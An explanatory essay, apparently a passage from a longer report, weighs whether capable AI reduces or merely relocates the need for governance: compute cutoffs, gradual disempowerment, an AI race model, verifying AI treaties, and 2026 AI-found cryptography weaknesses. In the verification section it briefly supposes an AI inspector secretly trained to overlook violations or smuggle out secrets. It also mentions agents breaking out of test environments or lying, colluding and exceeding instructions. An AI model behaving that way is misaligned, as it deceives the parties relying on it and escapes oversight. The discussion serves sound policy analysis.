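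Buterin mainly wants to reduce the need for strong governance, but he doesn't expect defence to be enough in every case. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested making developers and users liable for harm and, if that proved too weak, building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a permission each week, which would make this one of the most powerful instruments of governance ever built.

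More capable AI may also arrive too late to help with some decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the speed, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have been 31 hours. They accept that people can leave some problems for better AI to solve later. Other decisions have to be made before then, such as who controls the first very powerful systems, what legal status digital minds should have, and who may claim resources in space. Early decisions on these may be hard to undo once better AI is available.

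### Institutions that no longer need people

Even well-behaved AI might weaken people's control over their institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A company needs staff and customers. If AI does the work and generates the income, these institutions will have less reason to respond when people complain.

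This can happen without anyone seizing power. A ministry might replace its clerks because AI is cheaper, and a company might let AI set its strategy because its rivals do. Each decision may be sensible, and each system may do exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues also expect changes in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that earn more from AI than from human work can spend some of that money lobbying for laws that suit them.

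Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights in a country that hardly needs its people. Governments that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent. They often tax their citizens lightly and are not very accountable to them. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969, probably because its institutions were already strong. Retired people are another partial counterexample, since they no longer work but still have great political influence. However, they live in countries whose governments need workers.

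A supporter of the reduction view could reply that citizens will have AI too. Their agents could read every budget, follow every official and organise opposition with little effort. This would help people find out what their government was doing and agree on a response, but it would not give them back the ability to strike. So better AI could improve ordinary oversight while making the basic question of who controls the institutions more urgent.

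### Why skill alone does not end a race

Competition can stop even competent developers from using the safety methods they have. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is *c* − *s*. The team with the most progress wins, and its *s* is the chance that the world avoids disaster. Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

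Suppose no team knows any capability, not even its own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and a win is worth *e·s* more to it than a loss. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases disaster is now more likely by δ. Cutting safety therefore pays as long as *e·s*/μ is more than 1/*n*, and the teams settle at

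s = μ / (e · n), or 1 if that is lower

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows all the capabilities, only the leader's lead Δ matters. The runner-up can overtake by setting its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's level *s*, and it prefers this to losing if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

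The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 4 and *e* is 1. An *e* of 1 means teams would be as unhappy with a rival's safe victory as with a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

More rivals raise the risk here, and more knowledge of them usually does too. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to gamble, and the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. But with two teams, μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when each team knows its rival's capability as well as its own, because a team with a large lead learns that it can be careful and still win.

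In this model, making every team more capable by the same amount does not change the risk, because only the differences between teams affect it. If AI halved how much safety slows teams down, the risk with five fully informed teams would fall from 45% to 27%. Halving the enmity between teams would have the same effect. The model therefore supports the view that capability reduces the need for governance for one kind of progress, which is AI that lets developers be safe without losing much time.

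The results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, one team wins everything and only its safety matters, although a losing team's AI can also cause harm. Teams choose their safety level once and can't revise it as the race goes on. More safety always slows a team down, with no commercial benefit, although a company whose agents keep breaking out of their test environments may lose customers. Teams also can't make agreements with each other, which is the condition that governments could most directly change.

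### What an agreement would have to verify

Two countries that both prefer a slower, safer AI race can agree to one, but each needs to know that the other is complying. The agreement might limit how many chips a country has, what it trains on them, or how it uses the finished models.

| What inspectors check | Possible methods | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, satellite images, power use, visits to data centres | Chips bought before the agreement, smuggled chips, many small sites |
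| Training runs | Saved copies of the model, logs, and reruns of randomly chosen parts of the training | Training on undeclared chips, or better methods that need less computing |
| Use | Devices that record network traffic, reruns of a sample of the model's outputs | A copied model running elsewhere, or harmless-looking requests that serve a banned project |

Chips are the easiest to count, because few factories can make the best ones and large data centres use a lot of power. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Sixteen hidden H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, and 1,000 would take 29 days.

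Better AI would weaken such a limit. If improved methods cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, then after two years the 16 hidden chips could match the banned model in under seven months. The countries would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually it would cover computers that people own for ordinary reasons.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that countries could eventually use six largely independent approaches to verify compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A country that found a way around one approach would still have to get past the others. But many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attempt to defeat them. Baker and colleagues also warn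 that the same tools could help whoever runs them concentrate power.

AI could do much of the inspectors' work. It could search satellite images for undeclared data centres and compare millions of log entries. It might even solve the old arms control problem of showing that you are obeying the rules without revealing secrets. An AI inspector could examine a rival's code inside a sealed computer, report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then be deleted.

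Both countries would then have to trust the AI inspector. The country that trained it might have taught it to overlook certain violations, or to smuggle out secrets in its answers. Each side could send its own inspector and require both to approve each training run, but a government that wanted to stall its rival could have its inspector object to everything. If each inspector wrongly flagged 1% of 1,000 training runs a year, and they rarely flagged the same ones, people would have to investigate about 20 false alarms a year.

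Detection doesn't ensure a response either. International inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. AI could have analysed the samples faster, but the difficulty was what other countries were willing to do about the result.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography is a good place to compare the two views, because AI can now both find weaknesses and prove results about them. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used a Claude model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the weakness affected no systems in use. Finding it before anyone relied on HAWK may have prevented an emergency. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying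 that there could hardly be a better time for AI to learn to attack codes, because the world is now choosing new ones.

The new encryption methods are meant to resist quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. Many are based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results about them that an internal Claude model had found. The main result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, showing that their difficulty grows far more slowly with size than people had thought. To illustrate, when *n* doubles from 256 to 512, an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 2²⁵⁶ times as much work, while one that takes *n* to the power log₂*n* steps needs only about 131,000 times as much.

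The news site The Record reported that the proofs were machine-checked in Lean. That settled whether the theorems were correct as stated, but experts still have to judge whether the theorems state the right thing, as they do with any formal proof. A complete attack is easier to check. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the July findings, that anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the secret keys.

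Experts also had to work out what the attack meant for systems in use. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks early with several members of a panel of cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones against the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The speed-up applies as *n* grows, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength in another way. Ryan (2026) also concluded that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards.

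The panel used AI models to help estimate the computing resources the attack would need, so AI sped up part of the assessment as well as the discovery. CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon. It mainly recommends that organisations prepare by continuing to move to the new standards, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and making each one easy to replace. These precautions cost money and reduce speed, and no proof can determine how much to spend on protection against an attack that nobody has found yet.

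*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a second set of findings. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods.

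Outsiders could check the lattice results but had to guess at these. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other accounts, including those of a chief executive who advised assuming that both main kinds of web encryption were affected and a former National Security Agency (NSA) official who thought people were overreacting. Soghoian fears that organisations without solid information will rush the change and take down important systems.

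It is also unclear whether the government stopped the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, but that it was uncertain whether all of them had. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, and that the NSA might require security clearances and a first look at any findings. On 8 December, the agency disputed reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

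There is a reasonable case for a pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and an attack method is more dangerous than most mathematics. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because adversaries can make the same discoveries. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security.

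The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it sees each weakness first, it may want to use some of them before anyone repairs them. The US government has a process for weighing secrecy against safety, but Soghoian considers that process biased. More capable AI might better estimate the consequences of each choice, but people would still disagree about how much spying is worth.

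Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to. Adversaries already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that data are at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is how many years they must stay secret, *y* is how many years the move to new encryption takes, and *z* is how many years until someone can break the old encryption. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years, and it needs three years to change its systems. If attackers can break its encryption eight years from now, some records are already at risk. AI may shorten *z* to four years and help the hospital's programmers reduce *y* to one, but the records must still stay private for ten years.

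Anthropic and OpenAI had planned their own move for several years from now but are bringing it forward to the first half of 2027. Most organisations have fewer engineers and depend on suppliers, as the power company with the old copy of curl did. For them, finding the weakness and checking the proof probably won't be the slow steps.

### How to tell reduction from relocation

AI reduces the need for governance if people can drop a rule, an inspection or an approval without increasing harm or creating a comparable burden elsewhere. This must still be true once rivals and attackers have the same AI. If the work shifts to another institution, or the harm falls on someone else, AI has moved the need.

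| Area | Reduction | Relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Successful attacks fall, and organisations need fewer emergency patches and less outside help | AI finds more flaws, but governments must decide who learns of them and suppliers who repairs them |
| Bargaining | Agents settle disputes that regulators used to decide, and few people go to court | Courts spend the time on agents that lied, colluded or exceeded their instructions |
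| Races | Safety becomes so cheap that developers keep it up without a treaty | Every developer gets faster, and governments have to negotiate limits |
| Agreements | Cheap inspections catch cheating, and both sides accept the results | The parties argue about who built the inspector |
| Public institutions | Citizens use AI to correct officials and keep the power to remove them | Services improve, but people need new rights because their work no longer gives them influence |

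Researchers could measure the need for governance better by following a set of similar cases from start to finish than by counting rules, because a government can repeal a rule that people still need, and a secret restriction doesn't appear in any count. For each case, they would record how many hours people spent, how long each stage took and who suffered any harm. For cryptographic weaknesses, the stages would be discovery, proof, assessment, disclosure and replacement. The need would have fallen if AI cut the total time spent and attacks didn't increase. It would have moved if proof took days instead of months while disputes over disclosure grew from days to months.

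The results also depend on how long researchers follow each case. If a company replaces its compliance staff with AI, the need for governance may seem to have clearly fallen in the first year, but a regulator may have to hire some of the same people in the third.
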